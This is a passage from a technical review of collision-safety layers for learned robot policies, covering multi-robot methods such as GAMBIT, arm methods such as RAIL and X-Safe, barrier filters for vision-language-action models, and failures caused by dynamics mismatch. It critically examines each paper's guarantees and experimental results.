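In the earlier head-on example, both robots could hold their speed for another step only if the gap between them was more than 0.70 m. Suppose the gap is 0.65 m, A chooses first, and its policy ranks holding speed first. A needs 0.35 m to hold its speed for another step and then stop, and B needs 0.25 m for its stored backup, which is to brake immediately. The total is 0.60 m, so A may go ahead, but B has to brake. The joint assignment lets one robot use the spare room, whereas a rule that treats both robots alike would have stopped them both.

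### Two theorems

The first theorem covers a single step. If the stored backups do not collide with one another when the step begins, the algorithm finishes in finite time and gives every robot an action, and the new stopping trajectories do not collide with one another either.

Jain and colleagues sketch the proof. The algorithm must finish because it fixes each robot's action at most once. To show safety, they consider the set of trajectories that contains the new stopping trajectory of every robot that has chosen and the old backup of every robot that has not. At the start, this set contains only backups, which do not collide by assumption. A robot may fix a new action only if its stopping trajectory is compatible with everything in the set, so the set remains free of collisions after each choice. If a robot finds no such action, its backup stays in the set. When the last robot has chosen,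 the set contains one safe trajectory for each robot.

The second theorem is that a team repeating this procedure at every step never collides. The proof uses the same induction as for a single robot, because each step leaves the team with a safe set of backups for the next.

The backups therefore serve the same purpose as the "stay" action on a grid. Moldagalieva and colleagues' earlier version also rejected colliding motions, but it had no fallback when every motion would cause a collision.

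Both theorems hold for any policy, so Jain and colleagues could leave collisions out of the training reward. They first trained the policy to imitate 60,000 demonstrations by a slower planner, each with only four robots, and then trained it further with the safety layer switched on. They rewarded it for reaching goals quickly and penalised it slightly whenever the layer overrode its choice.

### How well the team performed

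The main simulations used 4 to 32 robots, typically in a space 6 m across, with up to a minute of planning time per problem. Jain and colleagues compared GAMBIT with five other planners, including a centralised planner that computes all the trajectories in advance, one based on a diffusion model, and reactive methods in which each robot avoids its neighbours by itself. GAMBIT had the best overall performance, and with 32 robots it needed only about a second of computation to bring the whole team to its goals. The reactive methods performed poorly in crowded scenes, where a robot sometimes has to move away from its goal to let others through.

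Jain and colleagues also removed parts of GAMBIT to see which ones mattered. When they removed the safety layer, trained the policy with a penalty for collisions and let it choose its accelerations directly, it performed poorly. They think this is because the policy then has to learn collision avoidance and coordination at the same time. When they kept the layer but replaced the policy with a simple rule that heads for the goal, the success rate also fell, so the robots relied on the layer for safety and on the policy to reach their destinations.

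They also ran 256, 512 and 1,024 robots in a larger arena with regularly spaced obstacles. None of the other planners solved these problems. With 512 robots, GAMBIT chose actions for the whole team in less than 100 milliseconds, which just fits within a step. They report a planning time below a few hundred milliseconds for more than a thousand robots, so a real team of that size might need longer steps and therefore longer gaps.

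No robot collided in any of the simulations. However, the simulated robots move exactly as the layer's model predicts, and the theorem already implies that such robots will not collide. The simulations therefore mainly show that the program contains no serious bugs.

The flight test is more independent. Eight multirotors swapped places in an arena with obstacles while cameras tracked their positions and GAMBIT chose new accelerations ten times a second. The aircraft reached 2.2 m/s and did not collide. Jain and colleagues give details of one such flight, which shows that the method can work on real aircraft but is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

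### Between the time steps

Both theorems apply to a model in which a robot reaches any acceleration immediately and holds it exactly. A multirotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so it follows the model only approximately.

The model itself can also miss collisions, because Jain and colleagues define a collision as two robots being too close at one of the time steps, and their collision checker takes a single state as input. If the layer applies this definition as written, two robots can clip each other between steps.

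Suppose two discs of radius 0.25 m pass each other in opposite directions, each at 2.2 m/s. In a 0.1-second step, one moves 0.44 m relative to the other. In the worst case, they are closest halfway between two steps, so at both steps one is 0.22 m ahead of or behind the other. If their paths are 0.45 m apart sideways, their centres are √(0.45² + 0.22²), or just over 0.50 m, apart at both steps, so the check passes. But halfway between the steps, the centres are only 0.45 m apart, and the discs overlap by 5 cm.

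It is unclear whether GAMBIT's software has this problem. The paper links to no code, and the collision routine may well test intermediate positions even if the paper doesn't describe this. The overlap would also be harmless if the modelled disc were slightly larger than the aircraft. Adding 3 cm to each robot's radius in the check is enough at these speeds and accelerations. But without such a margin or a continuous check, the second theorem's "collision-free for all time" holds only at ten instants in each second.

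The theorem also requires every robot to take part. If one robot's radio fails and it goes on driving, or if a person walks into the arena, the others have backups that are safe only with respect to one another.

### Safe but going nowhere

GAMBIT's failures were usually due to livelock, in which robots keep moving or correcting without getting nearer to their goals. This happened mostly around obstacles. For example, a robot might need to pass through a gap wide enough for its body but too narrow for the layer's safety margins, or its goal might lie directly behind an obstacle. In both cases, one or more robots kept repeating the same actions.

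Veerapaneni and colleagues saw the same thing on grids. When every robot always tried its most probable action first, pairs often alternated between the same few cells. Drawing the order of actions at random made this much rarer, presumably because one robot eventually tries something different. GAMBIT also draws its order at random, but it still gets stuck.

The safety theorems allow robots to shuffle back and forth forever, since doing so causes no collisions. Okumura and colleagues' theorem about reaching goals rules this out on suitable grids, but it relies on the top-ranked robot always being able to move round a loop. GAMBIT has no equivalent. Its backups guarantee that a robot can stop, but not that it can get past another robot.

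The obvious remedy is to look further ahead. LaCAM records which arrangements of the team it has already tried, so on a grid it will eventually find a way out if one exists. Jain and colleagues suggest putting their policy inside such a search, or training a stronger policy. The search would have to plan for all the robots involved, so it would lose some of the speed that makes GAMBIT usable in real time.

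### What each robot must know about the others

GAMBIT coordinates the team within every step, which is more coordination than some other methods need. Each robot has to know where its neighbours are and which trajectories they have already reserved, so the robots need either a central computer or several rapid exchanges of messages.

In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026), the vehicles do not communicate. Each vehicle surrounds itself with a disc large enough to contain any stop it might make after one more step. The disc has a radius of 3.25 m at the top speed of 3 m/s and about 0.43 m at rest. All the vehicles know the rule for drawing these discs, so a vehicle can draw a neighbour's disc by measuring the neighbour's position and speed.

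While two discs are apart, both vehicles compute the same dividing line halfway between the discs. If the discs overlap, the vehicles keep the last line they computed. Each vehicle may take an action only if it can then stop on its own side of every line. Such a stop always exists, because the one from the previous step still meets this condition.

This removes the need to know where other vehicles are going. In a simulation, 50 vehicles drove through a four-way junction without announcing whether they would turn or go straight on. The centres of any two vehicles stayed at least 1.03 m apart, and the vehicles would have touched at 0.80 m. The proof assumes that every vehicle moves exactly as modelled and detects every neighbour in range. Studt and Schildbach have not yet tried the method on real vehicles, and they chose the actions with an ordinary optimiser rather than a learned policy.

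Their theorem is also about discrete time steps, but the dividing lines make this less of a problem. A vehicle is on its own side of the line at the start and end of each step, so if it drives straight, it stays there throughout. On the tightest curve at top speed, it could cross the line by about 2 cm.

If the robots don't communicate, they must all have agreed on the rule beforehand. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that backup policies for several robots often need such an agreement. It also adds up the risks for all pairs of robots to get an upper limit on the team's risk when backups sometimes fail. In a team of ten, if each of the 45 pairs has a 1% chance of getting too close, and the backup then fails one time in ten, the team's risk is at most 4.5%.

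*NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026) requires no agreement between the robots. In this method, robot arms share a workspace, and each plans as if every other arm were trying to cause a collision. A neural network is trained to estimate whether an arm can avoid contact for a given time whatever the other arm does. Each arm then looks for a motion for the next 0.1 seconds that, by the network's estimate, will leave it safe for another 0.3 seconds. The method requires the exact positions of the other arms and their maximum joint speeds, but no information about what controls them.

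In simulation, teams of two, three and five arms running Chen and colleagues' method collided in 2%, 5% and 8% of trials. With CHOMP, a planner that optimises the motion of all the arms together, they collided in 14%, 32% and 68%. Planning jointly evidently does not make a team safe if nothing rejects the bad plans, and checking CHOMP's finished trajectories for collisions should have caught most of these. The arms running Chen and colleagues' method took paths about 27% longer than CHOMP's in the two-arm tests, and some got stuck when their goals were close together.

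Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the formal guarantee because it uses a neural network. The method does not assume that other robots cooperate, but cooperation still made a large difference in their hardest test, which used problems chosen so that the arms' direct routes collide. Two arms that both ran the method collided in 6% of trials. When one arm ignored the other and moved straight toward its goal, they collided in 39%. That arm could even hit the fixed base of its neighbour, which no controller can move out of the way.

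| Method | What a robot must know about its neighbours | Guarantee in the model | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMBIT | Their states, backups and newly reserved trajectories | No collision at any time step | 1,024 simulated robots; 8 multirotors |
| Studt and Schildbach | Their current states and a shared rule for drawing safe regions | No collision at any time step | 50 simulated vehicles passing through a junction |
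| NeHMO | Their exact states and how they can move | None | 5 simulated arms; 2 real arms |

### The missing experiment with RRT*

No published experiment appears to have used RRT* or dRRT* to check, correct or replace the actions of a learned policy in a team of robots. Chen and colleagues cite dRRT* as an example of a centralised planner but do not test it. None of the five planners that Jain and colleagues compared with GAMBIT belongs to the RRT family. Moldagalieva and colleagues' planner grows random trees, but only to estimate how far each robot is from its goal. A poor tree leads to a slower plan but does not affect the collision check.

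Speed is a likely reason. PIBT looks one step ahead and picks each robot's motion from a handful of options, so it can finish within a tenth of a second for hundreds of robots. dRRT* searches for whole paths for the team and has no fixed finishing time. If it checked every action, it would often miss the deadline, and the robots would brake.

Resolving livelock looks like a better use for dRRT*. Robots that are making no progress lose little by stopping, and once stopped they can wait several seconds for a search to finish. An experiment could have GAMBIT's layer stop a stuck group, have dRRT* plan a joint way out, and count how often the group then reached its goals. It is unclear from the existing results whether this would work, because many of GAMBIT's livelocks occur in narrow gaps, where dRRT*'s random samples are least likely to land.

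## Experiments with robot arms run by learned policies

A mobile robot can usually keep some distance from everything around it, but an arm has to reach between objects and touch some of them. A slightly overcautious safety layer can therefore make an arm's task impossible. The main experiments with learned policies use a single arm, so they don't test how the layer coordinates a team of robots. Two of the methods use tools from motion planning.

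### RAIL: a checked plan that ends in a stop

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, apply the induction argument about stored backups to imitation learning. They mainly use diffusion policies, which generate a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. In their tests with a simulated arm, a chunk has 32 actions, and the arm executes the first 8 or 16 of them before it starts on a new chunk. In the meantime, RAIL goes through these steps:

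1. It predicts the arm's state at the end of the current actions, and the policy proposes a new chunk from there.
2. It computes the arm's swept volume for the part of the chunk that the arm is going to execute, and checks this volume against the obstacles.
3. If the volume is clear, a failsafe planner looks for a collision-free way to stop from the end of that part. It has to choose only a few numbers, such as one per joint.
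4. If the planner succeeds, the arm executes the new actions, and RAIL stores the stop as the new backup. Otherwise, the arm executes the next piece of the old backup.

RAIL computes the swept volume by dividing the motion into short intervals and bounding each joint's angle over each interval. As a joint's angle θ changes, the point (cos θ, sin θ) moves along an arc of the unit circle, and RAIL encloses this arc in a rectangle. The position of every link depends on the joint angles only through these sines and cosines, so the rectangles for all the joints yield a set that contains the arm throughout the interval.

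The proof has two weak points. First, the range of angles depends on the joints' maximum acceleration, which Jung and colleagues take from the demonstrations with a small margin added. A policy that behaves unlike its demonstrations might exceed that limit. Second, the printed formula for the rectangle places it slightly too close to the centre of the circle, so it misses the middle of the arc. The accompanying proof describes the correct rectangle, and the software may well use that one. The error would be small anyway, about 0.6 mm for a point 1 m from a joint's axis if the joint turns by 0.1 radians in one interval.

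In one simulated task, a Franka arm (a common seven-joint research arm) picks a can out of a cluttered bin and drops it into another. The diffusion policy alone completed 78% of its runs, but only 58% without a collision, because it had learned to push other objects aside. With RAIL it completed 68%, all without a collision, though the runs took almost twice as many steps. RAIL did not help another policy, ACT, whose share of runs completed without a collision fell from 62% to 58%.

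Jung and colleagues also ran RAIL on a real Franka arm that had to move an object among wine glasses and stacked blocks. Planning took 0.42 seconds per chunk. They report that the arm did the task safely but don't say how many times they ran the experiment. Like gatekeeper, RAIL would be harder to use with a policy that acts on camera images.

### X-Safe: cutting away the configurations that collide

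X-Safe is closer to a sampling-based planner, but it doesn't connect its random configurations into a tree. Instead, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, use them to carve out a region around the arm's current configuration and keep the next action inside it. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. For each action in a chunk, X-Safe does the following:

1. It starts with a small box around the current configuration. In the Franka tests, the size of the box reflects a limit of 0.015 radians, or just under one degree, on how far each joint can turn in a step.
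2. It draws random configurations from the box and adds 28 more around the current configuration and the one the policy wants to reach next. It then tests them all for collision.
3. If few enough collide, the region passes a statistical test, and X-Safe goes to step 5.
4. Otherwise, it moves from each colliding sample towards the proposed motion until it finds a free configuration. It makes a flat cut there and throws away the side with the collision. Then it returns to step 2 with the smaller region, for up to 12 rounds.
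5. It draws a ray from the current configuration in the direction of the proposed action. If the ray leaves the region before it leaves the original box, X-Safe shortens the action in the same proportion.
6. If the region has still not passed after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it.

If the ray leaves the box after 0.015 radians but the region after 0.006, X-Safe multiplies the action by 0.4, so a proposed step of 0.010 radians becomes 0.004. It also cuts a step of 0.005 to 0.002, although the original step would have stayed inside the region. This slows the arm near obstacles but keeps it moving in the direction the policy chose.

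### Both methods on the same task

Beaudin and colleagues compared the two methods on the task with the can, using the diffusion policy that RAIL's developers had trained. They ran 200 episodes of up to 2,000 time steps each.

| Controller | Episodes completed | Time steps in collision | Average length in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| Policy with RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
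| Policy with X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

The text of *X-Safe* gives the last collision rate as 0.02% instead of 0.04%. Both rates are very low, but neither shows how many episodes included a collision. At 0.04%, the arm was in collision for roughly 85 of about 211,000 time steps, which could all come from one episode in which the arm leaned on something or from 85 different episodes.

RAIL's 0.8% is harder to explain, because Jung and colleagues measured no collisions on the same kind of task and their method is supposed to rule them out. Either one of the method's assumptions failed in the new test or the two groups counted collisions differently. Beaudin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

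X-Safe changed the policy's action on 54.2% of time steps and RAIL on 22.5%, yet the policy completed more episodes under X-Safe. The fallback in step 6 seems to be the reason. The arm used it on only 4% of time steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, the success rate fell from 66% to 44%, below RAIL's, because the arm kept getting stuck next to obstacles.

Beaudin and colleagues also tried X-Safe on a real xArm7 arm, with a policy that works from camera images. The policy had learned to put an object into a bin with nothing in the way, and they placed a cylinder in its usual path. For this test, they added a margin that triggered the fallback near the edge of a region even if the region had passed. Without X-Safe, the arm hit something in all 25 runs and completed 52% of them. With X-Safe, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed 44%, but successful runs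 took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The remaining failures were livelock, with the fallback pushing the arm away from the cylinder and the policy pushing it back. Twenty-five runs without a collision are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 11%.

In another test, a person steered the arm with a hand controller and deliberately aimed at obstacles. X-Safe consistently moved the arm away. When a new obstacle appeared partway through, the operator could no longer take the direct route through it once the system had added it to its model. Deliberately aiming at obstacles makes this a tougher test than running an ordinary policy, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts.

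### What X-Safe's guarantee covers

The statistical test comes from *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* (Werner, Cohn and colleagues, 2024). If more than a fraction ε of a region's volume is in collision, the region passes with probability at most δ. X-Safe sets ε to 0.02 and δ to 0.005, so a region that passes is very likely to be at least 98% collision-free.

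This limits the risk of an action to about 2% only if the action is equally likely to land anywhere in the region, which is not how policies choose actions. Suppose the arm collides only when its seven joints turn in one particular combination of directions, for example because that pushes the elbow into a shelf. Each joint can turn two ways, so the colliding part is 1/2⁷ of the box, or 0.8%. The region meets the 2% limit, but a policy whose actions fall in that part will hit the shelf every time. About eight of 1,024 random samples would collide, and the test allows ten, so the region would pass about four times in five.

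Real obstacles are unlikely to fill a corner of such a small box so neatly. The 28 extra samples would probably reveal the problem, since some of them lie around the proposed configuration, but the theorem does not include them. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes evenly spread actions. They consider this reasonable because the arm takes only one action from each region and because they measured fewer collisions than the theorem allows. The measurements are relevant evidence, but the first reason is weak because taking only one action from each region does not make that action random.

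As with statistical model predictive shielding, the risks allowed for single decisions add up. With δ = 0.005, the limit on the probability that at least one region is more than 2% in collision reaches 100% after 200 actions, less than a fifth of the way through an average episode. Keeping the limit at 5% over 1,057 actions would require lowering δ to about 0.00005, which would only about double the number of samples needed. But an evenly spread action could still collide 2% of the time, or about 21 times per episode. Also reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.00005 would take about 1.7 million samples for each test.

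Checking the action itself would take much less computation. Once X-Safe has shortened an action, one more call to the collision checker would show whether the resulting configuration is free, and a motion bound of the kind used to certify planned paths could cover the movement in between. The published algorithm has no such step, although the method it adapts, from *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), does include a final check. That method optimises a whole trajectory through a chain of these regions and then tests closely spaced points along it. If a point is in collision, the method cuts it out of the region and optimises again.

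### Whether 1,024 samples are enough

The theorem requires at least 2 log(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where τ is a setting that X-Safe fixes at 0.5. The logarithm must be natural, because the proof in the 2024 paper by Werner and colleagues derives the formula from a bound of the form e^(−Mετ²/2) for M samples. The minimum is therefore about 2,119 samples, but *X-Safe* lists 1,024. That would be enough with base-10 logarithms, which give a minimum of about 920.

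The method actually needs slightly more samples, because a region gets several chances to pass and each round uses a smaller δ to keep the total risk within the limit. The first round needs about 2,319 samples and the twelfth about 4,300.

X-Safe may still take enough samples. *X-Safe* gives 1,024 as the number of "particles", which in the earlier papers are the colliding samples that the program moves towards the path before it makes its cuts. The program in those papers draws either that number of samples or the number the theorem requires, whichever is larger. If X-Safe's software does the same, it meets the requirement. However, its published pseudocode uses the same symbol for the particles and for the samples it draws, so the paper alone doesn't show whether it does.

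Even if X-Safe draws only 1,024 samples, the shortfall is modest because the theorem's bound is loose. By direct calculation, a region with exactly 2% of its volume in collision has about a 0.8% chance of passing a single test, compared with the intended 0.5%. Over 12 rounds, the total risk is at most about 9%. The assumption that actions are evenly spread is a much bigger problem than the number of samples.

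Applying the same idea to a team of arms would take a lot of computation. In Werner and colleagues' 2024 tests, with regions required to be 99% collision-free, a region for one arm at a shelf took 0.8 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor, and a joint region for two arms took 43 seconds. X-Safe uses far smaller boxes and faster hardware, but Beaudin and colleagues tested it only on single arms.

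### Barrier functions for vision-language-action models

Many recent safety layers for arms use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the robot's state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The layer requires h to fall no faster than αh per second, where α is a constant. With α = 10, an arm 10 cm from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and an arm 1 cm away at up to 10 cm/s. The gap can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. Every control cycle, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that meets this condition and is closest to the policy's. The simple version assumes that the arm reaches the commanded velocity at once, so it shares the weakness of kinematic models.

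Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put such a filter around π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. They build h from a three-dimensional map of the obstacles and apply the condition at many points on the arm's surface, adding points for any object the arm is holding. They test it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles in the way.

VLPSA raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. An earlier filter that protected only the gripper reached 73.0%, and a version of VLPSA without the points for held objects reached 76.7%. Overall task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5% because the arm no longer knocked over objects it needed. But in the tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of these failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object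 that the filter blocked it from touching.

Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why a filter that covers the whole arm did not prevent every collision, although in theory it should. The sensors missed some obstacles, held objects slipped in the gripper, and contacts with the simulator's oversized collision shapes made the arm deviate from its commanded velocity. They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm, which moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The computed safety margin stayed positive throughout this one trial.

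*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a lighter filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and steers them away from one moving object. In simulation, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, and task success hardly changed. The filter updates the object's position every quarter of a second, and the object, which moves at 50 mm/s, can travel 12.5 mm between updates.

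When the optimisation problem has no solution, this filter lets the arm execute the policy's original action, whereas a layer with a stored backup would brake. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Better perception would remove only a few of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the object moved furthest from its starting point, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion lowered the collision rate from 22.4% to 18.4%. On a small real arm, the filter reduced the runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

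Outdated obstacle positions can remove nearly all of a filter's benefit. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. On average, 70.8% of episodes had collisions when the filter located the obstacles only at the start of each episode, compared with 76.3% without a filter and 26.9% when the filter located them at every step.

### What counts as a collision

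These rates are not directly comparable, because each group defines a collision differently.

| Experiment | What counts as a collision | Share of | Without the layer | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudin and colleagues, simulated Franka | The collision checker detects contact | Time steps | 31.3% | 0.04% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, SafeLIBERO | Visible shapes overlap, or an obstacle moves without recorded contact | Episodes | 76.9% | 8.8% |
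| Agarwal, moving object | The object is displaced by more than 1 mm | Episodes | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal, same episodes | The arm touches the object | Episodes | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | The robot touches any obstacle other than its target | Episodes | 76.3% | 26.9% |

Agarwal's two rows come from the same episodes, but the collision rate with protection is twice as high under one definition of collision as under the other. An object can be displaced without the arm touching it, for instance when another object bumps into it. Wilkinson and colleagues and Agarwal each ran π0.5 without protection for 1,600 episodes on the SafeLIBERO tasks with stationary obstacles. They recorded collisions in 76.9% and 83.4% of episodes, respectively, but the studies differed in other settings as well as in their definitions. None of the definitions accounts for force, so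 brushing against a box counts the same as smashing a glass.

### When the layer pushes the policy off its path

A safety layer that changes actions can put an imitation policy into situations its demonstrations did not cover. If the arm moved a sponge straight to a basket in every demonstration, and the layer moves the arm 10 cm to the left to avoid a bottle, the cameras show a view that was not in the training data. The policy's next action may be poor, which can take the arm even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

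Huang and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a real Franka arm with an obstacle in its path. They ran two vision-language-action models on two tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. Without the filter, the arm collided in every run. The filter prevented all the collisions, but π0.5 then completed only 5% of its runs. Without the filter, it had completed 30% on the sponge task despite colliding. GR00T N1.5 completed 40% with the filter.

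Their remedy is to train the policy for interventions. They used the same number of demonstrations but varied them more. The demonstrator took curved paths or passed to the left or right even though nothing was in the way. With the filter on, the models then completed 65% to 75% of their runs without a collision. Demonstrations that went around actual obstacles raised this to 75% to 90%.

These policies still needed the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on the varied paths and in 65% after training on the avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. Training on the varied paths teaches the policy to recover from a detour but doesn't reliably teach it when to make one.

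### Planning to the goal instead of correcting each step

*LAGO Policy* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters are too short-sighted when they correct one action or one chunk of actions at a time without taking into account where the arm is going. Its policy is trained to predict a goal along with its actions, such as the position from which it will grasp a teapot. If something blocks the straight line to the goal, or the goal is far away, a planner takes over. The planner finds a route with A* search and uses it to bend a smooth curve around the obstacle. Once the gripper is near the goal, the policy takes control again for the delicate part of the task, in a situation much like those in its demonstrations.

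In four real tasks, each with an obstacle that the policy had not seen in training, the policy succeeded in 5 of 20 runs alone, 10 with a local filter and 18 with the planner. In the pouring task, for example, a sudden upward correction by the local filter led the policy to open the gripper and tip over the teapot. Five runs per task is a small sample, but the planner did better than the local filter on every task.

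Here, a planner around a learned arm policy takes over and drives the arm to the goal, but without a safety guarantee. The planner treats the gripper as a sphere and ignores the rest of the arm, so the forearm could still hit something. It also weighs distance from obstacles against smoothness instead of enforcing a minimum distance. Shi and colleagues plan to extend it to the whole arm. Planning for seven joints would require something like RRT* instead of a grid search, and dRRT* could plan for several arms. The collision checker would then have to cover every link of every arm, and the goals would still come from the learned policy.

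## Where the robot does not move as the planner assumes

All the guarantees so far apply to a model of the robot. Basic RRT* relies on a kinematic model, which makes assumptions that no real robot fully meets: that robots change speed instantly, never slide sideways, follow their paths exactly, respond without delay, keep the same shape and load, and share a clock.

### The head-on example with worse brakes

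In the head-on example, two robots approached each other at 1 m/s, and the layer could let them hold their speed for another 0.1 seconds only if the gap between them was more than 0.70 m. That calculation allows for momentum but treats the brakes, the timing and the positions as exactly known. Suppose each robot picks up a load as heavy as itself. If the motors limit its braking force, it slows at only 1 m/s² instead of 2. Suppose also that the brake command takes effect 0.1 seconds late, and that each robot is 5 cm closer to the other than its sensors indicate.

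| What changes | Distance each robot needs | Gap needed | Speed of each robot on impact under the 0.70 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 m | 0.70 m | No impact |
| The brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.20 m | 0.71 m/s |
| Braking also starts 0.1 s late | 0.70 m | 1.40 m | 0.84 m/s |
| Each position is also wrong by 5 cm | 0.75 m | 1.50 m | 0.89 m/s |

The last column shows the result if the layer still uses the old rule, accepts one more action at a measured gap of 0.70 m, and then brakes. None of these errors is unusual, but together they more than double the gap the robots need, and the robots collide at almost full speed instead of stopping.

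### What breaks when each assumption fails

If robots can change speed instantly in the model, the layer predicts the wrong next state and, as in the head-on example, accepts actions that have no real backup. Fleet schedulers often use such a model. Roselli, Combrink and Zhang (2026), in *The Cost of Executability*, scheduled 21 to 40 robots as if they could start, stop and turn instantly, then simulated controllers that had to respect limits on speed, acceleration and turning. With no slack in the schedules, 50% to 55% of runs succeeded on an open map and 20% to 23% in a maze. Robots collided in 3.9% of runs on the open map and 7.7% in the maze, and most of the other failures came from robots falling more than 30 seconds behind. The collisions are partly due to the controller, which penalises getting close to another robot but doesn't forbid it.

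Sideways slip also makes the predicted next state wrong, and the robot may still be sliding when it starts its backup. In *KRAFT*, Sivaramakrishnan, Tangirala and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated car on a floor where one area had different friction, which the planner's model did not include. A controller that followed a single plan and corrected deviations as they arose collided in 16 of 30 runs and ran out of time in another 6.

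When a robot doesn't follow its planned path exactly, the collision checker tests configurations that the robot never occupies and misses some that it does. The same group tested this on a small physical model car. They had fitted the planner's model of the car to recorded drives on the same floor, so it should have been about as accurate as possible. On a course with turns, the car collided in all ten runs when it replayed the planned controls without correction. With a tracking controller, it still collided in eight.

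Delay undermines a backup because the backup is valid from one state, and a robot that receives the command late starts it from another. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also built a version of their system with stored braking manoeuvres. That version had one collision in 60 simulated runs and one in 20 real runs, and both times they noticed a delay in communicating the emergency manoeuvre.

A new load can affect both the prediction and the collision check, because extra weight lengthens the stopping distance and anything that sticks out changes the robot's shape. The closest test to this in *KRAFT* used light boxes that the simulated car could push but that were missing from its model. The car with only a tracking controller collided in 24 of 30 runs. This is indirect evidence about loads, because the boxes were also obstacles.

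A team's safety layer has to compare the robots' positions at the same moment. If A uses a position for B that is 0.2 seconds old, and B is approaching at 1 m/s, B may be 20 cm closer than the joint check assumes. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated warehouse fleets. Each new plan assumed that all the robots would start it together from predicted positions, but the predictions never quite matched the robots' real progress. Replanning more often helped on two crowded maps but not consistently elsewhere, and the paper suggests that frequent replanning may let timing errors build up. The study measured completed deliveries, not collisions.

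### Planning with the dynamics

The direct remedy is to plan with a model that includes speed, acceleration and steering. *KRAFT* does this with a relative of RRT*. To grow an edge, the planner picks a throttle and steering command, simulates the car for a short time, and adds the resulting motion to the tree, instead of joining configurations by straight lines. Each edge therefore has a speed, and the car could follow it if the model were right. *KRAFT* fits the model's wheelbase, steering offset and throttle gain to recorded drives. While the car drives, the planner keeps computing new plans from the latest estimate of its state, and a controller tracks the newest one.

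The version with stored braking manoeuvres also checks that the next piece of the plan, and the braking manoeuvre that could follow it, both stay at least a distance δ from every obstacle. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the real car never strays more than δ from the predicted motion, it will not hit a stationary obstacle. The proof is the earlier induction argument with the clearance added. It doesn't establish how large δ has to be, so the guarantee depends on the designer's estimate.

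| Course | Control method | Reached the goal | Collided | Timed out | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, turns | One plan with tracking | 2 | 8 | 0 | 15.3 s |
| Real car, turns | KRAFT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 s |
| Real car, turns | KRAFT with clearance check | 10 | 0 | 0 | 31.6 s |
| Real car, boxes | One plan with tracking | 4 | 6 | 0 | 25.9 s |
| Real car, boxes | KRAFT | 8 | 2 | 0 | 26.9 s |
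| Real car, boxes | KRAFT with clearance check | 9 | 1 | 0 | 45.6 s |
| Simulated car, boxes | KRAFT | 23 | 7 | 0 | 17.4 s |
| Simulated car, boxes | KRAFT with clearance check | 25 | 1 | 4 | 40.3 s |

Most of the improvement on the real car came from replanning. The clearance check reduced collisions from two to one in 20 real runs, which could easily be chance. The simulated results are stronger, with the check reducing collisions from 10 to 1 in 60 runs over both courses. The check also made the car much slower, because the car often braked when it could not find a new plan with enough clearance.

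Replanning was much less effective on floors that the model did not describe. In simulations with an unknown slope, a patch of different friction, speed bumps or pushable boxes, KRAFT reached the goal in 17 to 24 of 30 runs and collided in 6 to 12. On the speed bumps, it reached the goal more often than a car tracking a single plan, but it collided in 6 runs, compared with 4 for the car. These tests did not include the clearance check, so they do not show whether a fixed δ would be enough on an unfamiliar floor.

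More accurate models of robot motion also reduce the number of robots a planner can handle. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, compared models for wheeled robots that take two seconds to cross a cell at top speed and three seconds to turn a corner. They ran the plans in SMART, a physics simulator for large fleets, which *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (2026) presents as a way to test planners that ignore the robots' dynamics and assume perfect execution. Modelling turns cut the average time to complete a path by 27% to 33%, and modelling acceleration as well cut it by another 17% to 20%. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* similarly found that planning with turns made teams finish sooner on every map tested. In the SMART tests, however, modelling turns reduced the largest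 number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%.

### Using a learned model only near its data

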